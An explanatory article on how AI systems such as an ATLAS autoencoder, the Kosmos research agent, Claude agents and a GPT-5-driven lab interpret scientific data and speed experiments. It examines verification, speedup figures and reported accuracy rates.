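# Using AI to interpret scientific data and speed up experiments, and what this does to understanding

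## How does AI turn scientific data into a written answer?

Artificial intelligence (AI) in science covers computer systems that find patterns in measurements, help choose the next experiment and, increasingly, write up what the results mean. Scientists use them mainly because there is more data than people can read. A particle detector registers more collisions than any computer centre can store, and databases of genetic material hold billions of protein sequences, most of which no one has examined.

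AI systems used to interpret scientific data come in two broad kinds. A specialised model learns from one type of scientific data, such as protein sequences or particle collisions, and outputs predictions or classifications, usually as numbers. A language model learns mainly from text and code and answers in ordinary language. A research agent is a language model given a goal and tools so that it can plan steps, run code, search papers and write a report.

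When a specialised model produces a number, an expert still has to interpret it. A research agent also provides the interpretation, in a few readable pages. Even a reader who knows the field may be unable to tell from those pages whether the result is right or why it holds. This is largely because of what happens to the data before the agent writes its answer.

### From the instrument to the page

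The data pass through five stages: instrument signal, cleaned data, statistical result, interpretation and plain-language report. At every stage some information is lost, and the group of people who could go back and look at it changes.

ATLAS is a detector on the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the particle accelerator at the CERN laboratory near Geneva. It records the tracks and energy deposits that particles leave when two protons collide. The LHC creates far more data than anyone can realistically store, according to Caterina Doglioni, a physicist on the experiment whom Malone interviewed for *AI's black box problem*. A filter called the trigger therefore picks which collisions to store, and the rest are permanently lost. The ATLAS Collaboration's *Search for new phenomena in two-body invariant mass distributions* (2023), published in *Physical Review Letters* in 2024, used collisions that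 the trigger had kept because they contained an electron or a muon, the electron's heavier relative. Physicists on ATLAS can inspect the trigger's rules but not the collisions it rejected, so this search could not have found a new particle that left no electron or muon behind, however good the later analysis.

Cleaning turns the signal into objects that physicists can name. Software matches a cluster of energy to a track and labels the pair an electron, or groups a spray of particles into a "jet". Cleaning also removes candidates that fail the quality rules. The ATLAS team then kept only events with at least one electron or muon above 60 GeV of momentum perpendicular to the beam and at least one jet above 30 GeV (a GeV, or gigaelectronvolt, is a unit of energy). That left 166,055,597 events. The stored data still exist, so members of the collaboration could loosen a rule and rerun the selection,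 while readers of the paper have the list of rules.

A statistical result replaces the separate measurements with a summary, such as a curve, an average or a probability. A smaller experiment illustrates this stage and the next two. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) describes a research agent of the same name from the company Edison Scientific. One test of the agent used measurements from the brains of 17 mice. The original experimenters had switched on brain cells that regulate body temperature. Of the mice with these cells switched on, six cooled to about 22 °C and five stayed at 36 °C, while the other six mice were controls. Cooling protected the brain against injury, but switching on the cells without cooling did not, so the question was which chemical changes might explain the protection.

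Kosmos started with data that people had already cleaned, a table of how much of each small molecule the mass spectrometer had found. It checked that the groups were balanced, put the amounts on a logarithmic scale because they varied so widely, and tested which molecules differed between groups. It then found that those molecules mostly belonged to nucleotide metabolism, the chemistry of the building blocks of DNA and RNA. That answer leaves out the individual mice and every molecule that showed no clear difference. But anyone with the table and the code can repeat the analysis, and Kosmos's numbers matched the human team's almost exactly.

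Interpretation is the step from an analysed result to a claim about what it means. In the cooled mice, levels of the raw ingredients of nucleotides had fallen and levels of the finished products had risen. Kosmos attributed this to salvage, in which cells recycle used parts instead of building nucleotides from scratch. It then checked whether the products rose and fell together with the starting materials for new synthesis, found no strong relationship, and ruled out new synthesis. As Mitchener and colleagues point out, the data cannot support that last conclusion, because they record levels at a single moment. To tell which pathway is active, a biochemist needs to follow the flow of molecules over time.

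Other explanations drop out at this stage, and it takes someone who knows the biochemistry to put them back. Access to the code helps little, because rerunning it gives the same correlations every time and never exposes the mistake.

The last step is a plain-language report, which leaves out most of the technical detail and usually the logarithms, the failed attempts and many of the doubts. Some products keep a record of how the result was produced. Anthropic's *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available* (2026) describes software that attaches to each figure the exact code and computing environment behind it, a plain-language description of how it was made, and the full message history between user and agent. A reviewer agent looks for wrong citations, numbers with no traceable origin and figures that do not match their code. A patient user can trace a figure back to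 the cleaned data, but not to the signal that the instrument discarded. The mouse study also shows that an interpretation can go too far even when the code is correct.

### Classifiers

A classifier sorts items into categories that people chose in advance. In the early 2010s, physicists at ATLAS and at CMS, another LHC experiment, used classifiers in the search for the Higgs boson. A Higgs can decay into two photons, but much more common processes also produce photon pairs, which makes the rare Higgs signal hard to pick out.

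Training starts with labelled examples, here collisions marked "signal" or "background". Many come from simulation, because nobody can be certain what happened in any single real collision. Each example becomes a list of numbers, such as energies and angles. In a neural network, the most common design today, the list passes through layers of simple arithmetic units. Every connection between units has a weight, a number that multiplies whatever passes along it, and the last unit gives a score p between 0 and 1. At the start the weights are random and the scores are useless. A formula then measures how wrong each score is. A standard choice is

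loss = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

where y is 1 for signal and 0 for background. A true signal with a score of 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the loss; with a score of 0.1 it adds 2.3. The training program calculates for every weight whether a small increase would raise or lower the average loss, moves the weight slightly in the better direction, and goes through the examples again, often many times over.

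Researchers then test the model on labelled examples they held back from training, and choose a cut-off score. A higher cut-off gives a purer sample but loses more of the real signal. Malone cites a review which found that, without machine learning, physicists studying the Higgs would have needed between 15% and 125% more data to reach the same sensitivity.

The weakness of this approach is that it needs labeled examples. Somebody has to know what the signal looks like before training can begin, and there are no labeled examples for a particle that no theorist has predicted.

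### Rebuilding ordinary events to find strange ones

Anomaly detection does not need labelled data. The 2024 ATLAS search used an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each event through a narrow layer and then tries to rebuild it. Events that it rebuilds poorly are flagged as unusual.

Each collision entered the network as 1,287 numbers from a square table with a row and a column for each of 36 possible objects: up to ten ordinary jets, ten jets from b quarks, five each of electrons, muons and photons, and the energy that seemed to be missing. The table had 36² = 1,296 entries, and the physicists left out nine. The first half of the network reduced the 1,287 numbers to 800, then 400, then 200, and the second half expanded them back to 400, 800 and finally 1,287.

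Two hundred numbers are too few to copy just any event. The network can do well only by exploiting regularities that most events share, and training adjusts the weights until typical events come out nearly intact. An event that breaks the usual regularities comes out distorted. The measure of distortion is the mean squared error between the original numbers x and the rebuilt numbers x̂:

L = (1/n) × [(x₁ − x̂₁)² + (x₂ − x̂₂)² + … + (xₙ − x̂ₙ)²], with n = 1,287

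Suppose an event had only three numbers, 0.20, 0.50 and 0.10. If the network returns 0.21, 0.48 and 0.10, the error is about 0.00017. If it returns 0.35, 0.30 and 0.10, the error is about 0.021, or 125 times as large. ATLAS used the logarithm of this error, L, as each event's anomaly score.

The physicists trained the network on a random 1% of the collisions, roughly 1.7 million. They couldn't guarantee that all of these were ordinary, but they judged the chance that any involved a new particle negligible. They also argued that a few such events would shift the general spread of scores without creating a false discovery. They ran the training 50 times from different starting points and used the run with the median error, to avoid picking a lucky one.

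Scores across the whole dataset peaked near −10.8. The loosest of three cut-offs, at −9.1, kept about 1.4 million events, under 1% of the total. None of these events is a discovery by itself, because a high score means that the network rebuilt the event badly, and among 166 million collisions many ordinary ones are unusual in some way.

The last step used older statistics. For the events above the cut-off, the physicists calculated the mass that a parent particle would have had if it had decayed into, for example, a jet and a muon. Known processes give a smoothly falling curve, and a new particle would add a bump at its own mass. The team had kept all nine of these masses out of the network's input so that its selection would not distort the curves. The largest bump appeared in the jet-and-muon curve near 4.8 TeV (a TeV is 1,000 GeV). It was not significant once the physicists allowed for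 the many places where a bump could have appeared by chance, and it was absent from the samples with stricter cut-offs. The search found no significant deviation from known physics. Malone wrote in 2026 that these techniques had yet to find a new particle.

That null result rules out less than it may seem to. The ATLAS Collaboration ran simulated events from five speculative theories through the network. Events from two of the theories, one of them a simple model of dark matter, looked so much like ordinary collisions that they scored lower than the rest. A particle of that sort could easily be in the data without the network flagging it.

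### Research agents

The written answer comes from a language model, not from a classifier or an autoencoder. On its own, a language model only produces text, one fragment at a time. To turn it into an agent, a programmer puts it inside a loop. Software gives the model a goal, a description of the data and a list of tools. The model writes a next step, often a short program. The software runs the program and adds the output, such as a table or an error message, to the model's input. The model then writes another step, and the loop continues until the model produces a final report or the process reaches a limit on time or cost.

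AI agents lose coherence after enough steps, and Mitchener and colleagues designed Kosmos to address that problem. A scientist supplies a dataset and a broad objective. In each cycle, Kosmos runs up to ten tasks in parallel. Data-analysis agents write and run code in notebooks (files that keep code together with its output), while literature agents search for papers and read them. Kosmos adds summaries of the findings to a shared record, which its designers call a world model, and uses that record to set the next cycle's tasks. A run lasts up to 12 hours and on average involves 166 data-analysis tasks, 36 literature tasks, about 42,000 lines of code and 1,500 papers. At the end, Kosmos writes three or four reports in which each statement cites a notebook or a paper.

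In the mouse study, the shared record allowed findings from one task to guide another. After the data analysis pointed to nucleotides, a literature agent searched for earlier work on nucleotide salvage and found papers that describe it as an energy-saving response to cold and to lack of oxygen. This strengthened the salvage explanation, and Kosmos then tested the competing one.

The citations make a Kosmos report much easier to check than an unsourced essay. Outside scientists who checked a sample of statements found about four in five accurate. Mitchener and colleagues assume an expert takes 15 minutes to read a paper, so an expert checking everything would need 375 hours just to read the 1,500 papers. Detail can also be lost in the shared record, because Kosmos plans each new cycle from summaries of the earlier work.

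### A larger search in 2026

In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic credited agents running its Claude models with discovering an enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. The company said in its announcement, *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), that the agents worked with only high-level direction from its scientists.

Biologists normally search sequence databases with automated pipelines, which look for relatives of known systems and sort the hits by features chosen in advance. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues point out in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, the technical paper behind the announcement, that such a pipeline misses anything unusual that those features don't capture. (The ATLAS autoencoder has a milder form of the same limit, since it can flag an event as unusual only on the basis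 of its 1,287 numbers.) An expert looking at the raw sequence can notice things that nobody thought to list, but experts are few and the databases double in size every four years. Anthropic wanted to know whether language models could do some of this work.

*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes the run. The team wrote a single brief asking the agents to find new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, in a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters. For each task, one agent planned and did the work while a second reviewed it, and either could add tasks to the list. The search took 949 sessions over 21.5 hours, and nobody intervened. The agents recovered about 200,000 reverse transcriptase clusters, scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins, and filed 19 reports for people to read.

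The discovery came from a detour in which one agent read the raw DNA letters next to an unusual enzyme and wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". Before it wrote this up for the team, the agent worked out how many copies there were, checked whether any known system looked similar and went through published papers. The pattern consists of 3 to 21 copies of a unit about 200 letters long, beside the gene for the enzyme and a partner gene. It resembles CRISPR, a type of repeat that biologists first noticed as a curiosity in bacterial DNA and that later became the basis of gene editing. Human scientists in Anthropic's laboratory then found that cells make a set of distinct short RNA molecules from the repeats. In published data from one virus, these molecules made up as much as 8% of the virus's RNA 15 minutes after infection. Nobody yet knows what the system does, and the team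 has not shown that the enzyme is active or that it edits genes.

Researchers dispute how much of the credit belongs to the agents. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, says his unpublished work describes the same patterns, and he had kept drafts of it on a private Claude account. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), which draws on reporting by CNN, reports that he does not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work and says he cannot demonstrate that it did. He thinks the search probably involved more prior knowledge and human direction than the word "autonomous" implies. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin made a related point, telling reporters that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists. Outsiders cannot yet compare Mestre's drafts with Anthropic's results. If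 they match, that would support the pattern itself but weaken the claim that agents found it unaided.

Yoon and colleagues used transcripts of the sessions to find the moment when the agent noticed the repeats. But the campaign consumed 215.6 million tokens, the fragments of words, code or DNA that a language model handles one by one. Reading them all at 300 tokens a minute would take about 12,000 hours, so in practice the human readers depended on the agents to decide which 19 findings to show them.

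### Right, and understood

Anyone who has the DNA sequence can count the repeats and confirm that they are there. A result is verified when people have checked that it is correct by methods their field accepts. It is understood when people can also explain, defend and challenge it. Biologists can verify the repeats but do not yet understand them, because they cannot explain why the repeats are there.

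A clear explanation still needs to be checked. Kosmos's account of the cooled mice is easy to follow and may well be correct, but nobody has taken the measurements that would verify its claim that the mice were not making new nucleotides.

"Not understood" can also describe either a fact in nature or the machine that led people to it. With the viral repeats, people can see the pattern but don't know its function. In the ATLAS search, no physicist can fully explain why the network rebuilt a given collision badly, but the conclusion doesn't require that explanation because the network only chose which events to look at. The finding rests on the mass curves, which the physicists fitted with a formula they could write down and had settled on before they looked at the masses in the real data. David Sutherland, a theoretical physicist at the University of Glasgow, told Malone that he puts reproducibility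 ahead of interpretability, though philosophers of science disagree about how far that can go.

The network in that search is opaque, meaning that people can see all its parts but cannot follow how it gets from input to output. Opacity is different from secrecy. Particle physicists often share their tools openly, and ATLAS published the layer sizes, the training method and the rule for when to stop. A competent programmer could rebuild the autoencoder from a few paragraphs of the paper. But the code only specifies how to build and train the network, and it contains no line such as "flag events with too many muons". The information that separates an ordinary collision from a strange one is in the weights, and the layer sizes imply there are about 2.9 million of them. A physicist could print every weight, but a single one means almost nothing alone because it acts only in combination with thousands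 of others.

Anthropic does not publish Claude's weights, and publishing them would not make them easier to interpret. Researchers with access to the model can explain some of its behavior. Yoon and colleagues trace Claude Mythos 5's detection of the repeats to particular internal signals that respond to repeated DNA. It is harder to determine from the model's internals why the agent then judged this repeat worth reporting.

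## How much faster does AI make experiments?

AI can reduce the data scientists need to reach a conclusion, the trials they need to find what they are looking for, or the hours they spend on the work themselves. Company announcements and news reports tend to give one figure for speed, and readers have to work out which saving it describes and what the comparison was. This matters because a laboratory can do one part of its work ten times faster and still finish the project only a little sooner.

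### Less data

Without classifiers, physicists searching for the Higgs would have had to collect 15% to 125% more data, depending on the analysis.

When a rare signal sits on a large background, physicists measure sensitivity roughly as S/√B, where S is the number of signal events and B the number of background events. Doubling the data doubles both, so sensitivity rises only by a factor of √2, or about 1.4. A classifier can improve sensitivity without new data. If its cut-off keeps 80% of the signal and 28% of the background, sensitivity rises by a factor of 0.80/√0.28, or about 1.5. Matching that gain with more data would take 1.5² = 2.25 times as many collisions, or 125% more, which is the top of the range. The 15% at the bottom corresponds to a sensitivity gain of only about 7%.

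At a steady collision rate, an analysis that needs two years of data with the better classifier would need four and a half years without it. Hiring more physicists would not have shortened the wait, because the accelerator limits how fast data can be collected. The comparison is fairly well controlled, since a physicist can run both methods on the same collisions.

The Higgs case fits a wider pattern described in *The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier* (2026), which compares AI with older methods of analysis across the sciences. AI most often improves on traditional statistics by using more computation. When compared with scientific computing, such as large physical simulations, it more often matches or improves on the older method with much less computation. Specialised models can then replace the simulation, especially in Earth and space science. The saved computer time helps climate scientists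 a great deal, but it hardly helps a biologist who is waiting for cells to grow.

### Fewer trials

Many experiments are searches. A chemist looking for the mixture with the highest yield from ten ingredients, each at one of five concentrations, has almost ten million mixtures to choose from. Bayesian optimisation is a standard way for a program to find a good mixture after testing very few.

The program first fits a statistical model to a handful of measured trials. For any untried mixture, the model gives a mean m, its best estimate of the yield, and a standard deviation s, the uncertainty in that estimate. The uncertainty is small near mixtures the chemist has already measured and large far from them. A rule turns m and s into a score for each candidate. The laboratory runs the candidate with the highest score, and the program refits the model with the new result.

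One widely used rule is expected improvement (EI). It is the average amount by which a trial would beat the best result so far, counting any trial that falls short as zero. If the model's predictions follow a bell curve, the average works out as

EI = (m − best) × Φ(z) + s × φ(z), with z = (m − best)/s

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below z, and φ(z) is the height of the curve at z.

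Suppose the best yield so far is 50. For one candidate, the model predicts a yield of 52 with an uncertainty of 1. Then z = 2, Φ(z) is 0.977 and φ(z) is 0.054, so EI = 2 × 0.977 + 1 × 0.054 = 2.01. For another candidate, it predicts 49 with an uncertainty of 8. Then z = −0.125, Φ(z) is 0.450 and φ(z) is 0.396, so EI = −1 × 0.450 + 8 × 0.396 = 2.72. The laboratory tests the second candidate because its EI is higher, even though its predicted yield is slightly below the current best.

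This choice makes sense because the size of a possible improvement matters as well as its likelihood. The candidate at 52 would beat the record about 98% of the time, but only by about 2 on average. The candidate at 49 would beat it only 45% of the time, but by about 6 on average when it did. If the trial of the candidate at 49 comes out at 57, that becomes the new record and the safe candidate at 52 is no longer worth running. If it comes out at 47, the chemist has used one trial, but the program can now predict results in that region much more accurately.

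The choice depends heavily on s being right. If the true uncertainty of the second candidate were 2 instead of 8, its expected improvement would be 0.40 and the safe candidate should have been tested first. A program with badly calibrated uncertainty estimates will therefore waste trials, either by testing candidates with little chance of improvement or by staying too close to what it has already tried.

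The formula contains no chemistry. It takes three numbers and returns one, and it would work the same way for an alloy, a battery or a cake recipe. A chemist can repeat the winning mixture and confirm that it gives 57 without knowing why, and the search gives nobody a reason to find out.

Researchers measure the speedup as an acceleration factor, which is the number of trials a reference method needs to reach a target divided by the number the program needs. *Benchmarking self-driving labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the published factors for automated laboratories and found a median of 6, which means a search that would have taken 120 trials takes 20. The factors varied widely and tended to be larger in searches with more variables. The reference method is often random sampling, though, and an experienced chemist would probably do better.

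A good specialised model or language model can also reduce the number of trials needed by proposing better candidates at the start. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (August 2026) reports that Claude designed proteins to bind to 15 targets and succeeded for 14. Between 22% and 35% of the individual designs bound, depending on the set-up, while Anthropic gives 10–15% as typical for current design campaigns. At those rates, a laboratory would make three to five designs for each success with Claude, compared with the usual seven to ten. But the 10–15% is a general figure for the field, and some targets are much easier than others, so a firm comparison would require testing both methods on the same targets.

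### Robots in the loop

In a closed-loop experiment, a program uses the results so far to choose the next trial, and robots often run the trials. This can save time in two ways that are easy to confuse. The program may reduce the number of trials needed, and the robots may run more trials per day.

The A-Lab in Berkeley, California, bakes powders into new materials, scans them with X-rays and uses each result to choose what to make next. *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) reports that it works roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher. This is a reported speed rather than an acceleration factor, and it describes how fast the lab repeats this cycle, not how soon it finds a useful material. The lab's best-known paper, from 2023, later needed a correction after outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new. The lab also still needs people.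 When a rack jams or a powder runs out, the robots stop, and a graduate student gets an alert and tries to fix the problem from bed.

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks ran a far larger closed loop and published an unusual amount of detail about it. They wanted to cut the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, a way of making proteins without living cells. Scientists break open bacteria and add DNA encoding the protein they want to the extract (the lysate), along with salts, buffers, energy sources and building blocks. The ingredients interact, so changing the amount of one can change the best amount of another.

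In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe a loop in which OpenAI's language model GPT-5 designed plates of 384 tiny wells. Each plate held 78 different mixtures in four copies, plus standards and controls. Software rejected designs that the equipment could not carry out. Ginkgo's robots in Boston then mixed the ingredients, left them to react, usually for 20 hours, and measured how much of a green fluorescent protein had formed. GPT-5 received the data, wrote notebook entries about the results and designed the next plates. Over six months and six rounds, the laboratory tested about 36,000 mixtures, including some outside the main series.

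The best mixture made the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the baseline of $698, which was calculated from a mixture that Olsen and colleagues had published in 2025. Part of the reduction came from yield, which rose from 2.39 to 3.04 grams per litre, and the rest came from cheaper ingredients. Multiplying price by yield gives about $1,283 for a litre of the new mixture, against $1,668 for the old one.

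Most of that second saving came from Ginkgo's standard procedure rather than from GPT-5's choices. The procedure fixed lysate at 25% and DNA at 5 units in every well, while Olsen's mixture had 30% lysate and 8.7 units of DNA. Lysate and DNA made up over 90% of the cost of the baseline mixture. Based on the reagent costs that Smith and colleagues give, the smaller amounts of both appear to account for roughly five-sixths of the fall in cost per litre. GPT-5 still had to find a mixture that kept the yield high with less lysate and DNA, which it did.

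After the third round, Ginkgo's staff also switched to a different DNA template and improved how they prepared the lysate. For the fourth, they gave GPT-5 internet access, tools for data analysis, more of the laboratory's own measurements, and Olsen's paper, and results jumped. So many things had changed at once that nobody can say how much of the jump came from the language model. OpenAI counts from this point in *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), and says that GPT-5 took three rounds and two months to set the new record.

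The 40% is a limited measure of speed because Smith and colleagues compared their result with a published number from another laboratory. They did not compare GPT-5 with an ordinary Bayesian optimiser or a team of biochemists given the same robots and the same 580 plates. It is also not clear that testing 36,000 mixtures saved any trials. The robots made it practical to run that many, and Smith and colleagues believe it would not have been possible without a laboratory of this kind.

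The yield also depended on the container. Staff measured the record yield by hand in 2-millilitre tubes, where more oxygen reaches the reaction. In the small wells that the robots used, the same mixture gave 0.29 grams per litre, close to the roughly 0.25 estimated for Olsen's. Another new mixture gave 0.72 in the wells and cost only slightly more per gram in tubes. When the team tried one of its mixtures on twelve other proteins, nine were detectable, six of them in quantities large enough to see on a standard gel. OpenAI lists the single test protein as a limitation, along with the need for people to improve protocols and handle reagents.

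GPT-5 also offered explanations for its results. For instance, it noted that wells with spermidine, a cheap additive, had a median yield of 0.253 grams per litre, against 0.131 without it, and suggested that spermidine stabilises nucleic acids and helps the protein-making machinery. Smith and colleagues call its explanations plausible but in need of further experiments. GPT-5 had chosen the mixtures with yield in mind, so wells with spermidine could also have differed in their other ingredients. In the first three rounds, a second language model, acting as a senior scientist, graded the designs and the reasoning behind them. The best mixtures came from both high-graded and low-graded designs, so a persuasive rationale was evidently a poor guide to which mixture would work, though the grades may still have had some use.

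Before a loop can run, somebody has to connect the instruments, and most laboratory devices have their own software. Anthropic's *Previewing the Model Hardware Standard*, from August 2026, describes a shared specification that lets AI agents control laboratory instruments. Each device gets a driver, which is software that accepts simple commands such as "read temperature" or "set temperature". The driver also produces a reference file listing the device's capabilities and safety limits. Anthropic says that this reduces integration time from weeks or months to hours or minutes. The weeks or months are what laboratories typically need, and the announcement includes no side-by-side trial.

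Early users gave more specific figures. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University ran dose-response experiments, which measure how an effect changes with the amount of a substance, about three times faster than before. Their agent coordinated instruments and cameras attached to three computers with incompatible interfaces. QuEra, a company that builds quantum computers, used an agent to develop a controller that restores its lasers to the required frequency 99.3% of the time without human help. But scientists at the drug company Genentech had to explain to Claude that errors caused by foam in the samples were a physical problem, not a software bug. The standard does not yet cover equipment without a programming interface.

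### Staff time

Most scientists who use AI have no robots. They use it to save their own time on reading, writing and analysis. The broadest recent evidence comes from Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) at Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *AI in Science*, they combined about 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised models, and a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain.

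The scientists reported saving nearly 7 hours a week on average, and they put most of that time back into research. They used language models for general analysis, coding and manuscripts, and specialised models for predictions, simulations and classification, with little overlap between the two. About 47% described their use of AI as intensive, and only 7% used it rarely or never.

The 7-hour figure may be inaccurate for two reasons. Hall points out in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that the study recruited scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. The figure also relies on each scientist's own estimate of how long the week's work would have taken without AI. People can easily misjudge that, particularly for tasks they would not have attempted without it.

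People spend some of the saved time checking AI outputs. Mihai Codreanu, an economist at Google and one of the study's leaders, told Hall that 89% of those who save time spend more than a tenth of it on checking, and 46% spend more than a quarter. For someone who saves 7 hours, a tenth is 42 minutes and a quarter is an hour and 45 minutes, so most respondents still came out well ahead by their own account. These figures don't measure how well the checking works.

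In May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data or findings of *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024), a paper by an MIT doctoral student in economics, and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. It did not publish the details of its review, citing student privacy. The paper had seemed to offer stronger evidence than a survey. It reported that when a large company introduced an AI tool to 1,018 materials scientists, those with the tool discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents. Prominent economists had praised the paper, and newspapers and policy reports had cited it.

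MIT's decision left the field without what had looked like a large study of actual discoveries, rather than of the hours scientists thought they had saved. The decision is not evidence about whether such tools work. Articles written before the announcement still contain the old percentages.

Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) tries to estimate the effect from records of 207,000 research sessions. According to 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告：全球科研产出或拉爆16倍* (2026), a Chinese news account of the study, researchers who made full use of current AI could hand it 27% to 52% of the hours in a new project, with a median of 38%. Output would roughly double in statistics and computer science. The 16-fold increase in the headline assumes complete automation. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) adds that laboratory work limits the gains in biology and chemistry. These are scenarios based on what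 Claude can do, and Anthropic, which sells Claude, did not measure whether the number of discoveries rose.

For *Science at the Frontier*, OpenAI researchers Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists who used the company's AI. Reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's scientific messages. In the researchers' survey, 98% of respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, most often because it would help them finish tasks faster. Liao, Shan and Chatterji warn that gains in some tasks may do little for overall progress while other essential tasks remain slow.

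### Why a tenfold gain shrinks

Suppose a project takes 100 days, 40 for analysis and 60 for laboratory work. If AI does the analysis ten times faster, the analysis takes 4 days and the whole project takes 64, which is only about 1.6 times faster. If the scientists then spend a quarter of the 36 saved days checking the results, the total becomes 73 days.

In general, if a fraction f of the work goes k times faster and the scientists spend a share c of the saving on checks, the new duration as a fraction of the old one is

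T = 1 − (1 − c) × f × (1 − 1/k)

With f = 0.4, k = 10 and c = 0.25, T is 0.73. When no checking is needed, the formula is what computer engineers call Amdahl's law. Increasing k soon makes little difference, because even instant analysis with no checking would leave the 60 days in the laboratory.

Running fewer trials can therefore save more time than speeding up the analysis. If a better choice of trials halves the laboratory work, the same project takes 43 days instead of 73. In a field where nearly all the work happens on a computer, projects are limited by computing time and people's attention rather than by laboratory work. That may explain much of the difference between the estimates for statistics and those for biology.

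The example assumes that the stages happen one after another and that scientists carry out the same project as before. But they may use the saved days to start another project. A laboratory might then produce more papers a year even though each experiment takes as long as before.

### More ideas than anyone can test

In the Google study, 44 per cent of the scientists said that their main bottleneck had moved over the previous two years towards later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection, and 41 per cent said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. This kind of validation bottleneck arises when ideas and predictions come faster than anyone can test them.

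The survey cannot establish that AI caused the change or that the additional hypotheses are worth testing. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the study did not look at the quality of the hypotheses, although he suspects many are plausible enough to be worth testing. About half of the respondents also said that AI encouraged safer projects in their own work, so an increase in hypotheses does not necessarily mean that they are more adventurous.

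Two widely quoted cases show how quickly a research agent can produce a good hypothesis. Both involve Co-Scientist, a Google DeepMind agent that directs several subagents to propose, criticise and rank ideas. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes the case of José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London whose team had spent most of a decade working out how certain pieces of DNA that carry antibiotic resistance spread between species of bacteria. In 2024, before the team had published the answer, he described the problem to Co-Scientist. Two days later it returned five hypotheses, and the top one was the team's own answer, that the DNA acquires tails from viruses and uses them to get into new hosts. Penadés asked Google whether it had access to his computer, and Google said no.

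The team had spent much of the ten years on experiments to test the idea, and Co-Scientist did no experiments, so the agent did not do ten years of work in two days. *New Scientist* reported in 2025 that the agent had also received a 2023 paper by Penadés and his colleagues, whose title already stated that these DNA elements steal tails from viruses. The agent still had to propose that the tails could come from viruses of different species, which was a real step. If the team had thought of it earlier, they might have saved years, as Google DeepMind says, but only because they would have known which experiment to do first.

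The other case includes a laboratory test. Gary Peltz at Stanford University was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis (scarring). He chose two candidates from his own reading and experience, and Co-Scientist chose three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, while two of Co-Scientist's blocked fibrosis and promoted regeneration. With only five drugs, chance could explain the difference. If two of the five were going to work and the five were split at random into groups of three and two, both successes would land in the group of three 30% of the time. The drugs have also not yet been shown to work against fibrosis in patients, and showing that takes far longer than a test on cells.

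Vivek Natarajan, who helps lead Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist project, says that one invented claim on page 10 can invalidate the agent's entire output, and that finding it may take a scientist with deep expertise. Checking the output for such errors adds a step before laboratory testing.

How much slower the laboratory is depends on the field. A mathematician can write a proof in a formal language and have a computer check it, so writing and checking proofs can both speed up. A biologist with a predicted protein function has to make the protein and test it in a living system. Gamble observes that in many laboratory sciences, checking the AI's output is the experiment, so verification time is also research time.

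Governments and companies are paying for automated laboratories to speed up experiments. The US National Science Foundation has committed $100 million to a national network of them. But James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford who builds virtual laboratories run by AI, told Hall that automation still covers a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder to automate. The equipment can also be extremely expensive. Robots can work through the night, but they cannot make a cell line grow faster. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) likewise describes experimental validation as expensive and time-consuming.

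For now, laboratories have to choose which ideas to test. In principle they could rank hypotheses much as a Bayesian optimiser ranks mixtures, and Codreanu expects AI to help with this. But the optimiser has a single quantity to maximise and an estimate of its uncertainty about each candidate, and a list of hypotheses comes with neither. Someone has to decide how to weigh a hypothesis that is easy to test but would add little against one that is doubtful and expensive to test but would matter far more if true. The uncertainties are also hard to estimate. Google DeepMind says that getting agents to state calibrated confidence in open-ended scientific reasoning is still an unsolved problem.

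## How often does AI read the data correctly?

A laboratory that can test only a few of an AI agent's ideas needs to know how often the agent reads the data correctly. That rate varies with the kind of statement the agent makes, the model and the person checking.

### Kosmos, one statement at a time

Kosmos, which analysed the data from the cooled mice, has the most detailed public accuracy count of any research agent. Mitchener and colleagues took 102 statements from three of its reports and sorted them into results of data analysis, claims from the literature, and interpretations that combine the two. Independent scientists then tried to confirm each statement with their own analysis or literature search, without seeing Kosmos's code or the papers it had cited.

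Evaluators judged 79.4% of Kosmos's statements accurate. The rate was 85.5% for data analysis, 82.1% for literature and 57.9% for interpretations, which fits counts of 47 out of 55, 23 out of 28 and 11 out of 19. With a sample of only 19, the true rate for interpretations could be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. Mitchener and colleagues suspect that Kosmos tends to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones, and the evaluators noticed that its claims were often too strong.

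A scientist usually needs several statements to be right at once. If a conclusion rests on five independent statements, each with a 79.4% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is 0.794⁵, or about 32%. If three of the five are data analyses (each with an 85.5% chance of being right), one comes from the literature (82.1%) and one is an interpretation (57.9%), the chance that all five are right is about 30%.

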